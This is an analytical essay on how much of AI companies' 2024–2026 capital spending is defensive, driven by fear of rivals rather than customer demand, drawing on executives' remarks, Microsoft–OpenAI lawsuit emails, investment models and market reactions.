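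Famous races such as the one for the atomic bomb also make second place look worse than it usually is, so reasoning from them about AI assumes an unusual case. The blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or does not. Electricity, cars and computers developed in many small steps, and countries that adopted them late did not fall under the power of those that adopted them first. On this view, a company or country two years behind in AI will have somewhat worse AI, unless AI begins to improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes permanent.

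Decisions not to race are easier to overlook, because histories that begin with large programmes will tend to leave out governments that were afraid, waited and came to no harm. Germany decided in 1942 not to race for an atomic bomb, partly because its officials wrongly thought the Americans were unlikely to succeed, but it surrendered before the mistake could matter. The Soviet decision to build only a handful of early missiles turned out well, as no American attack followed.

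AI companies can test their rivals' products, an advantage that Compton and Ellsberg's colleagues did not have. They know much less about a rival's unreleased models, or about what that rival would do if everyone else slowed down. Compton could not have learned through testing that Germany had decided not to build a bomb, because there was no bomb to test.

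## What AI companies say, write and do

Historians later read what officials such as Compton and Groves had written about their fears. Lawsuits have already made public some emails in which managers at Microsoft and OpenAI discussed how much to spend on AI. These emails are better evidence of motive than chief executives' remarks to investors and journalists, though those remarks are quoted far more often.

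### Too little or too much

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether cloud companies might have built too much by the following year, and what return Alphabet expected. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He said that if Alphabet did build too much, it could use the surplus across its other products.

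Pichai discussed only what would happen if Alphabet were spending too much, but NBC DFW reported that he had said it might well be. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, thought Pichai's remark and a similar one by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that game theory and fear of missing out were driving the spending.

But Pichai did not mention a rival, and a company with no rivals could have said much the same. NBC DFW also reported that the chip maker Nvidia claimed a cloud provider could earn $5 in rent for every $1 it spent on an Nvidia server. At that rate, ignoring running costs, a provider loses $1 for every $1 it spends on servers that sit idle, and misses $4 of profit for every $1 it fails to spend on servers that customers would have rented. Even a monopolist should therefore buy a server with only a one-in-four chance of being rented. Nvidia had an interest in a high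 figure, but the same reasoning applies to any product with a good profit margin. Pichai's remark is consistent with both hedging against rivals and pursuing high returns. It leans slightly towards rivalry because he also warned against not being "at the front", which implies a comparison with other companies.

Zuckerberg was more explicit in September 2025. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, quotes him as saying that misspending that much would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He said that a company that planned for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive in five years when it was possible in three would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history. A company with no rivals would lose only two years of profit, so his worry makes most sense if a rival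 could get there first. He was also hoping for new products, so his remark points to both motives, with more weight on rivalry than Pichai's.

In the interview extracts in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg called an AI bubble "quite possible". He recalled that builders of railways and fibre-optic networks had taken on too much debt and failed, which let others buy their assets cheaply. A company that expected such a sale and had nothing to lose by waiting would wait. Zuckerberg evidently thinks Meta would lose more by waiting than it would save.

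He also wanted Meta to have far more computing power per researcher than any other laboratory. Meta could spend less and still meet that target if its rivals stopped adding computers, so at least some of its budget seems to depend on what they spend. The target doesn't show whether Meta is protecting its business or trying to win, and plentiful computing also helps it recruit.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, instead attributes his company's spending to customer demand. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, he wrote that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion that year "on a hunch". He said customers had already committed to use a substantial portion of what its cloud division was building, with OpenAI alone promising to spend over $100 billion. The division's AI services were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $15 billion a year. That is little compared with $200 billion,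 but Jassy explained that Amazon pays for land, power and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers.

This points to returns as a motive, and contracts are better evidence than a chief executive's opinion about risk. But Jassy also called AI a "land rush" and said Amazon was investing to be the leader. People hurry in a land rush to claim land before others do, so he seems to have preemption in mind as well.

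Some of Amazon's customers may be hedging too. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) describes a survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% of whom said the risk of falling behind had led them to invest in some technologies before they knew how these would help. Only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. These are mostly companies that buy AI, which spend far less than developers and face a different decision, so their answers do not explain why Google or Anthropic develops it. The survey does suggest that part of the demand Jassy describes comes from fear.

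All three executives were talking to people whose money or goodwill they needed. Citing the risk of falling behind helps a manager who cannot yet show a return, since nobody can check the size of a loss that never happened. Citing demand can be useful too. Amazon's shares rose more than 5% on the day of Jassy's letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026).

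Pichai has justified Google's investment by both the risk of underinvesting and strong demand. He stressed the risk in 2024, when Google's cloud revenue was growing at 29% a year. Two years later it was growing at 82%, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, emphasised demand. His motives may have changed, or he may have picked the better argument each time, though both arguments can be true at once.

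Some of the investment figures that companies announce are meant for politicians. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then picked up his apology to President Trump for not being sure what number Trump wanted. Meta's finance chief later said that the sum covered all of the company's American investment plans, including ordinary business operations.

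### A pause if everyone pauses

Whether spending counts as defensive depends on what a company would do if its rivals stopped. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, nearly that question at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. She asked whether, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause the development of bigger models, he would advocate a pause to give regulators and society time to catch up. "I think so," he answered, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

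Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, often gets credit for the same answer, but he was agreeing with a milder remark Hassabis made in another session, that a slightly slower pace might be good. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* distinguishes the two occasions. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper by quoting Amodei straight after Hassabis, as if he had also endorsed a pause. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei says he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years until AGI to his own of one or two.

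Transformer concludes that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. We cannot tell this from Hassabis's answer, because players in an assurance game would also welcome a joint pause. To distinguish the two, Chang would have had to ask whether DeepMind would keep to the pause even if it could break it unnoticed.

Hassabis's reasons also concerned society and safety, and he did not mention protecting Google's search business. The pause would cover only bigger models, so Google could keep building data centres for its cloud customers. His answer therefore suggests that rivalry speeds up frontier research at DeepMind, but it does not show that Alphabet spends to hedge.

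Supporting a pause also commits DeepMind to nothing, because nobody expects every company and country to offer one soon. Governments might still have taken him at his word, and that small risk makes the remark slightly more credible than one with no possible consequences.

### Microsoft and OpenAI in private

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Musk's lawyers selected them to support his claims, so they are a partial record, and evidence of either greed or fear would have suited him. PBS reported that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't help to interpret the documents.

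The documents still show how Microsoft's managers reached, or refused, several deals.

| Date | What managers were weighing | What Microsoft did | Points mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Winning OpenAI from Amazon's cloud, and publicity for its own cloud, Azure | Offered $50 million of computing over three years | Returns |
| August 2017 | Far more computing, for an AI that would play a video game | Refused, and Google got the contract | Returns |
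| January 2018 | A larger deal, or losing OpenAI to Amazon | Held back | Returns |
| June–July 2019 | A gap of several years behind Google | Invested $1 billion | Hedging, with some returns |
| January 2023 | A projected return of $92 billion | Invested $10 billion | Both |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's staff leaving for competitors | Offered to hire them | Hedging and preemption |

Fear of losing a prestigious customer to a rival was not enough to make Microsoft agree to OpenAI's 2017 request for Azure services, which would have cost around $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the deal made sense only if it directly brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently, according to Windows Central. Early the next year, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI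 would "storm off to Amazon" and criticize Azure in public, but he doubted that preventing this was worth the price.

By June 2019 Scott had a different fear, that Microsoft was behind its rivals in building language models. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an email exchange from when Microsoft was considering the investment. In it, Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss laboratories that competed to build game-playing AI. They had since used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of Google's BERT-large model, even with Google's design to work from. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it gained a year to build it into products and move on to bigger ones. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had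 just jumped by ten percentage points. Scott wrote that the more he looked into the gap, the more worried he became.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, and told her it explained why he wanted to do the deal. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment the following month.

This email is the most direct evidence among these documents that fear of a rival led to spending on frontier AI. Between the refusal and the investment, Scott sharply raised his estimate of what Google could do, and Microsoft then invested, as a hedger would. The email had also come out in an earlier antitrust case against Google, so Musk's lawyers were not the first to select it. But most of the email is redacted, and the deal on offer had improved, with Microsoft now getting exclusive rights to be OpenAI's cloud provider and a licence to sell its technology. Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded,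 Microsoft would make its real money from OpenAI's use of Azure.

Microsoft might have made the investment even with a guarantee that Google would advance no further. Scott was worried about what Google could already do, and Microsoft would still have been years behind. Some spending prompted by fear therefore falls outside the defensive share as defined earlier, because it pays for catching up with existing products.

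Microsoft's motive for the later investments is harder to determine. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* treats the email as proof that he invested to save his company, and says the deal may be the largest financial hedge in corporate history.

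But the threat in Nadella's comparison is OpenAI, the company he was about to pay. He told the court he had wanted rights to OpenAI's technology and had wanted to keep some expertise inside Microsoft. Fear of OpenAI explains those aims better than it explains investing $10 billion in the company. The fear shaped the terms of the deal but may have had less to do with its size.

Microsoft also had an ordinary financial reason to invest in OpenAI. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, a 14% chance of success would have been enough to break even on average, before allowing for the years of waiting. An investor with no fear of Google could have made the same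 investment. Microsoft also seems to have wanted OpenAI to increase its sales before investing more. Mira Murati, then a senior manager at OpenAI, noted in 2022 that Altman had told staff they needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, and many employees threatened to leave. Over a weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to take them in, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors. The plan was partly preemption, because it would keep these people away from rivals, and partly a hedge, because it would protect Microsoft's own supply of AI models. Microsoft also had a financial motive, since it had $13 billion in OpenAI to protect.

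OpenAI had no business to defend when it began. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His argument combined the "better us than them" motive with preemption. If Google had credibly given up AI that year, Altman would have lost his main argument for starting OpenAI.

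Money came up soon afterwards. Musk published a line from the diary of Greg Brockman, another founder, in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman replied that Musk had cherry-picked the line from a passage about whether to accept Musk's terms. The line shows at most that one founder was also thinking about his own return. Neither document is much evidence about OpenAI's spending in 2026, when it has hundreds of millions of users and sells advertising to some of them.

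### Shares in the competition

Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI. The stake is worth about $230 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported by The Next Web. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google had invested several billion. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic has sold many more shares since then, so these sums are a poor guide to each investor's current stake.

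A 27% stake in OpenAI would cover only part of any value that moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. To make up for each dollar Microsoft lost, OpenAI's value would have to rise by about $3.70, which could happen if most of OpenAI's growth came from new markets.

The investments have also brought in customers. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and by the time of the trial Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon rents computers to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it earns something whichever of them is ahead. These deals would also have appealed to an investor who wanted only a return, and they suggest both financial and defensive motives.

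Google and Microsoft both own shares in other AI developers and also build their own models. Google owns part of Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models, and Microsoft has released three models of its own. If they are building models as a hedge, they must think their shares alone protect them too little. They may also simply expect their own models to make money.

Microsoft has given up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology but can still use the technology until 2032. This suggests hedging, because a hedger mainly needs access for itself, while a company trying to keep rivals out would have fought to keep the licence exclusive. It is only weak evidence, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds and Microsoft may have got something in return.

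### Apple buys instead of building

Apple has largely stayed out of the race to train the most capable models. Its capital spending in its 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, roughly a tenth of Amazon's in 2025. Its voice assistant, Siri, could already pass questions to ChatGPT, and *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, published by Sources in January 2026, discussed a partnership under which Gemini would power Siri.

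Apple shows that a large technology company does not have to build frontier AI. It had the cash to copy its competitors and did not, so companies can also resist herding. But its choice fits the theory of hedging well. In the self-driving example, a firm had no reason to build the technology in advance if it could license it for no more than the cost of building it. Apple earns most of its money from phones, and a better Google chatbot does not replace the phone it runs on. Google also wants to reach iPhone owners, so it is willing to supply Apple. Alphabet could not protect its search engine so cheaply.

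Apple may simply have expected a poor return from training its own models. If so, this is mild evidence that building frontier AI is not clearly profitable for a company with no cloud customers to share the cost, and that companies that do build it have some further reason. Apple's managers may also have misjudged the technology, as Scott did before 2019.

Apple's protection would fail if AI changed the device itself. OpenAI said in January that it was on track to show its first device in 2026. If people began to replace their phones with such devices, Apple would need more than a rented model, possibly soon. Apple has the money to start late, but Microsoft took six months to reproduce BERT-large, a tiny model by today's standards, which suggests that money and a published design aren't enough to catch up quickly.

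### China as a reason to hurry

When Amodei said at Davos that he would prefer a slower pace, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, pointed out that he could just slow down. He answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

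Taken literally, Amodei's remark means that Anthropic would slow down if China could not keep up. He fears a national or global loss, so his motive is closer to "better us than them" than to protecting Anthropic's sales. But he left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which would also have to agree to slow down. Earlier in the conversation, he described Anthropic's revenue as growing from $100 million in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2025, and said that more capable models earn more. That would be a reason to keep building even if China had no AI industry. His remarks point to both hedging, in a broad sense, and financial returns as motives.

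Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He took some risk by publicly attacking the policy of a government that buys and regulates AI, which makes his position more believable than a speech about patriotism. But a ban on chip sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

American officials have used competition with China to justify speed, but their conduct is mixed. Beddoes summed up the Trump administration's approach as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China, in the hope of tying China to American suppliers. A government that mainly feared Chinese AI would be unlikely to sell China the chips to build it, so commercial gain and influence must also be important motives. Others in Washington seem more afraid of Chinese AI. That same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced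 a bill to give Congress oversight of chip exports.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers made a different case in a January 2026 report, comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution and arguing that countries that embrace AI could pull ahead of those that don't. This argument rests largely on AI's economic returns, because a country would grow richer by using AI well whether or not China did the same.

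China's published aims for AI are ambitious, but they do not quite describe a sprint to AGI. In 2017 its government said it aimed to make the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. China has also hesitated to accept American chips. Transformer reported in January 2026 that suppliers had paused work on parts for Nvidia's H200 chip while waiting to see whether China would allow imports.

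If China's government wanted above all to reach AGI first, it would probably have let American chips in. Keeping them out would help Chinese chip makers grow and leave the country less exposed if the United States cut off supplies. This is also a hedge, but against American export controls, so China might continue it even if American laboratories stopped work.

Official plans may not fully show a government's intentions, and Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons to build better models. Their products show that China can develop advanced AI. American officials and executives who infer from this ability that China would race whatever the United States did are reasoning as Compton did about Germany. The same reasoning happened to be correct about the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

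## How large the defensive share may be

Microsoft's emails and Apple's choice to rent a model show that fear of rivals can change what a company spends, but not by how much. Measuring a company's defensive share would require knowing what it would spend if its rivals stopped improving their AI while its own customers kept ordering as before. No AI company has published such a figure, and perhaps none has worked it out.

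Economists could test whether fear of rivals drives spending if a court or an export ban stopped one laboratory's work for a year without revealing anything new about demand. They could then check whether the other companies cut their budgets. Cockburn and Henderson could look for such reactions in drug research because they had more than 17 years of budgets for narrow research programmes. Frontier AI has only a few large spenders, and they spent most of the money in the last three years. The best available estimates therefore come from models, and none of them measures the defensive share itself.

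### A race compared with an efficient plan

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that a price cut increases sales by less.

In the model, companies invest to compete for a few dominant positions. Each company counts everything it expects to win, including what it would take from competitors, although that part adds nothing to the total value of AI. Companies therefore keep investing after further investment stops being worth its cost to society. Investing early gives a head start, so they also hurry, and they finance some of that early investment with debt and circular deals.

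Later the companies find out how productive AI is. If it is very productive, the boom can continue. If not, they have to sell specialised equipment that few others want, and the more debt they have, the more they lose. One company's failure can spread to others that own its shares or depend on its orders.

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's numbers to match company accounts and disclosed deals. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to calculate the sector's surplus, which is its revenue minus capex and debt payments, for total investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus shrinks as companies commit more. It can turn negative if AI is half as productive as they expected and some financing deals fail.

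The elasticity of demand matters because it affects where a company's new revenue comes from. Suppose a data centre costs 6 and earns 10. If demand is elastic, perhaps 8 of the 10 comes from people who would not otherwise have used AI, and 2 from a competitor's customers. If demand is inelastic, perhaps only 3 comes from new use and 7 from the competitor. The company builds in both cases, but the data centre is worth building for society only in the first, where revenue from new use exceeds the cost of 6. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, because the answer depends partly on uses of AI that do not exist yet.

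If investment is 1.5 to 3 times the efficient level, one-third to two-thirds of it is excess. If AI capex in 2026 is about $600 billion, the rough estimate given earlier, the excess would be $200 billion to $400 billion.

This excess differs from the defensive share, and the two can even have opposite signs. Suppose two companies can each buy units of AI equipment at a cost of 1, and each unit earns 7 minus the total number of units that both have bought. Suppose these earnings include everything AI is worth to society. The best total is then 3 units, which leaves 9 after costs. If the companies compete, each buys 2, for a total of 4, so they invest a third too much. But if one company were sure that the other would buy nothing, it would buy 3. The defensive share of its 2 units is therefore minus 50%. The share is negative because a rival's equipment lowers what the company's own equipment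 can earn.

Investment can also be entirely defensive without any of it being excessive. In the earlier example of two firms with an existing business, each builds AI only because the other might, and together they end up 100 worse off. If their customers gain more than 100, society is still better off.

The efficient level of investment is also open to dispute. *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind*, a 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, argues that private investment in AI is naturally too low because much of the benefit goes to people other than the investors, and that the American stock market boom is correcting this. If those benefits are larger than Rungcharoenkitkul's model allows, the true ratio is below 1.5. The defensive share would stay the same, because companies' motives do not depend on what society gains.

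### How a break-even investment can be defensive

Wachter and Wachter work in the other direction. They assume that companies invest sensibly, then calculate what managers must expect from AI to justify the spending. A sensible company keeps buying equipment until the last purchase only just breaks even, with an NPV of zero. In the simplest version of their model, leaving out the chance of further breakthroughs, the amount of equipment that companies want is

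*K* = *z* × [*α* / (*r* + *δ*)]^(1 / (1 − *α*))

Here *z* is the productivity of the AI sector, *r* the return investors require, *δ* the share of its value that equipment loses each year, and *α* the share of the sector's income that goes to owners of capital. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, the amount of equipment companies want also rises 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter find that an increase of about this size would justify the investment they expect in 2027.

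By itself, that increase would add about five percentage points to economic growth by 2030. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used the tasks that AI can do to estimate that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. His estimate predates much more capable models, which may explain much of the gap. But some of the spending may also be defensive, which would make it weaker evidence of how productive managers think AI is.

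Wachter and Wachter treat AI companies as a single sector that maximises its own earnings, so no company in the model can take business from another. With their figures, $100 of equipment must bring in about $40 in its first year to break even. Suppose a company's last purchase brings in exactly that, with $28 coming from new customers and $12 from existing profit that a rival would otherwise have taken. If the rivals stopped investing, the $12 would be safe anyway, and the equipment would be worth only $28 a year to the company. The company would then not buy it, so the purchase is entirely defensive.

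By the same formula, if protection provides 30% of the return on the last purchase, new business has to provide only 70% of *r* + *δ*. The table assumes that *α* is one-third, a common figure for whole economies, and that companies did not buy their older equipment for defensive reasons.

| Protection's part in the return on the last purchase | Rise in productivity that would justify the investment | Cut in AI equipment if rivals stopped |
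|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold | None |
| 10% | 2.3-fold | 15% |
| 30% | 1.6-fold | 41% |
| 50% | None | 65% |

The cuts are larger if more of the sector's income goes to capital, which seems likely for data centres. With an *α* of one-half, the 41% becomes 51%. But the calculation ignores the customers a company might win from rivals that had stopped improving, and serving them would take more equipment.

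The last row implies that companies would invest as much as they do now even if AI had not become more productive at all. That is hard to believe when customers are buying so much AI.

### Evidence of real demand

*알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자* (정, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 36%. Revenue was 103% higher than a year before. The margin makes the newest equipment look slightly more profitable than it is, because accountants spread the cost of chips over several years and most of the cost of this year's purchases has yet to reduce profits.

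Prices also suggest that customers need the computers now. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that hourly rental prices have risen even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips. A company hoarding chips for a future race would want the newest ones, so customers who pay more for old chips probably have work for them. The article also cites a projection that in 2026 AI chips will take up 60% of the output of one of the most advanced production processes at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, up from 9% in 2025.

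*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) gives some contrary evidence. Ordinary companies that own AI chips often use them less than half the time. Cloud companies are sizing their new data centres partly for AI agents that customers do not yet use on that scale, so a shortage today could become a surplus in two years.

Signed orders are less certain than they look. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) warns that the large totals in the press mix signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent. OpenAI reportedly has a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, on undisclosed terms. Goswami puts OpenAI's commitments from 2025 at about $1 trillion, compared with annualized revenue of roughly $20 billion at the time, and cites an analysis in which outside funding covers 75% of its operating costs. Oracle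 can count on its order only while OpenAI's revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding the company.

The laboratories' sales are growing fast enough to make some of these promises plausible. BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*, a summary of a bank's research, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and projected that it would reach $50 billion by the end of June. Anthropic's filing shows actual revenue of $16.3 billion for those six months, which is consistent with growth at about that rate.

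Customer demand limits the defensive share of the cloud companies' spending, because the definition of that share holds customers' orders fixed. But if every laboratory paused, those orders would fall too, and the cloud companies' capital spending could fall by much more than their own defensive shares.

### What shareholders made of it

Alphabet's third-quarter results, published on 28 October 2026, showed record capex of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The next day its shares closed 12.64% lower, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The fall wiped out around $500 billion of market value.

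Investors learned several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the 13% fall was about capex. Earnings were $2.12 a share, when analysts had expected about $3. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) blamed AI search's failure to make enough money. 정 adds that earnings would have missed the forecast even without a fall in the value of Alphabet's shares in SpaceX and Anthropic.

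Even if higher spending caused a company's shares to fall, the spending could still have been the right decision. In the two-firm example, a firm that learns its rival will build AI can expect its profit to drop from 100 to 50 if it builds AI too, and to 20 if it doesn't. Building is the right response, but the firm's shares would still fall on the day it announced its programme if that was how investors found out about the threat. Disappointing news about AI search could also lower Google's share price, by suggesting that its main business needs more protection than investors had thought.

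In *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, Subhani (2026) expects the companies to keep spending because they need computing power to stay competitive, and describes the contest as a game of chicken. In chicken, a driver who is sure the other will keep going does best to swerve. The comparison suits preemption, in which companies spend in the hope of making their rivals give up, but it doesn't suit hedging, because a hedger that is sure its rival will keep going spends more.

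An opinion article by Hoffman (2026), *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*, appeared three weeks before Alphabet's fall. Shareholders may struggle to make Alphabet and Meta stop, because the founders hold most of the votes. They can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the companies to raise money and pay staff in shares.

### Other explanations for the spending

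In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), David Cahn of Sequoia made an early case that rivalry drives AI investment. He asked readers to imagine owning the only AI company and being certain that AI would change the world as much as the internet had. He thought they would take their time, see what customers paid for and improve their designs before building more. He argued that real cloud companies cannot wait because they have a large business to defend and when one expands, the others are pushed to expand too.

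The thought experiment is useful because it separates belief in AI from haste. It also suggests that the defensive share is larger over one year than over ten, since Cahn's patient owner would build most of the data centres eventually. But it describes a monopoly, not a company whose rivals have merely stopped advancing. Cahn also uses "defense" to mean that spending on this scale keeps out companies that could not survive a large loss, which is closer to preemption. His firm invests in start-ups, which he expected to benefit from cheap computing, so he had no reason to play down the excess.

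Goswami calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that falling behind could destroy a company while overinvesting only costs it money. But a company can fall behind only if its rivals advance, so the same argument fits an assurance game just as well.

Several other motives could produce the same budgets. The table compares what a company with each motive would do.

| Why the company spends | A rival stops for reasons unrelated to demand | Demand falls but rivals keep advancing | Shareholders object |
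|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Cuts | Cuts little | Continues unless short of money |
| Return from customers | Little change | Cuts | Continues and points to its orders |
| Herding | Cuts if other companies do | Follows the others | Continues while the others do |
| Managers' taste for size | No change | Cuts slowly | Cuts if shareholders have enough power |
| Cheap capital | No change | Cuts when lenders retreat | Cuts, because money costs more |
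| Belief in transformative AI | Little change | Little change while the belief lasts | Continues if it can pay |

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained in 1990 why a sensible manager might copy other managers' investments. In their model, employers do not know which managers are good. Good managers tend to notice the same signs and so agree with one another, while bad ones guess at random. A manager who copies others therefore looks good, and if the investment fails, everyone can blame bad luck. Managers may copy an investment even if they privately think it is poor.

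Sundar Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the boom contained "elements of irrationality", a remark Goswami quotes. Such a manager might say this, but so might a hedger. Herding explains less well why companies keep spending more than others expect. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts forecast that the cloud companies' capex would grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% each year. A manager who only wanted to avoid failing alone could have kept spending near the forecast.

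Managers may like running larger companies because size brings them more prestige and pay. This probably makes budgets somewhat bigger, but it does not explain their timing. The five companies had plenty of cash in 2022 and 2023, yet their capex rose sharply only in 2024, and managers' preference for size is unlikely to have changed so suddenly.

Cheap money is a more plausible explanation for the investment. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Outstanding loans from private lenders to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing in 2016 to about $200 billion by 2025. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which investors temporarily overvalue AI companies, which speeds up investment. In the model, the extra equipment raises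 the income of people who save a lot, which lowers interest rates and can keep investment high after share prices fall back.

If cheap credit were the main cause of the spending, companies should have cut their plans as borrowing became more expensive. By June, the BIS had noticed that borrowing costs for some AI companies had risen relative to those of safer borrowers, and Subhani reports a further rise in the autumn. Yet the four largest cloud spenders' plans for 2026 did not fall between June and October, and may have risen by as much as $50 billion. Companies had already committed much of that year's budget, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test.

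Managers who sincerely expect AI to transform the economy are the hardest to tell apart from hedgers, because both would keep spending through a dip in demand or a shareholder revolt. An owner who expected AGI within two years would hurry even without rivals, since each month of delay would cost a lot of profit, although Cahn's example of the patient owner suggests that belief alone does not create haste. The two motives differ clearly only in the table's first column, where a leading AI company stops for a reason unrelated to demand, and that has not happened yet.

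Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, suggest another motive. They think the most likely outcome is that large companies and their partners will sell AI below cost until customers find it too difficult to switch, which would keep newcomers out. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, newcomers could buy fibre networks cheaply and use them for decades, but AI chips lose their value too quickly for that. This is preemption, and any estimate of the defensive share will include some of it.

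### Cloud companies, laboratories and governments

For the cloud companies, a defensive share of 10% to 50% of AI capex seems reasonable. This judgement uses the table derived from Wachter and Wachter's formula and assumes that protection provides between 10% and 30% of the return on the last purchase. A smaller share is hard to reconcile with what the companies' managers write and do about rivals, and a much larger one would understate the demand that already fills their data centres.

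Alphabet's accounts show that these proportions are plausible. It plans to spend up to $205 billion on capex in 2026, which would have to bring in about $82 billion in its first year to break even. A tenth to three-tenths of that $82 billion is $8 billion to $25 billion, or 3% to 10% of Google's annual search revenue. A manager who has watched AI change how people look things up could easily believe that much revenue was at risk.

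The defensive share is probably near the bottom of the range at Amazon and Oracle, because they build mostly for customers who have placed orders. It may be near the top of the range or above it at Meta, because Meta has few outside customers for its computers and wants more computers per researcher than any other laboratory.

There is no useful range for the defensive share of the laboratories' computing. Goswami cites a forecast that running models for users takes about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. A laboratory would still need that part if its rivals stopped, so only research and training could be defensive. In Gan's model, laboratories cut these by 30% when one of two rivals almost stopped. If a real laboratory would do the same, and research and training take between one-third and two-thirds of its computing, the defensive share is 10% to 20%. If it would cut them by 90%,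 the share could reach 60%.

The defensive share could also be negative. If a laboratory's rivals froze their models, it could win their customers with each improvement without worrying that they would match it, so it might do more research than it does now. This is more likely for a small newcomer than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which now have large revenues of their own to lose.

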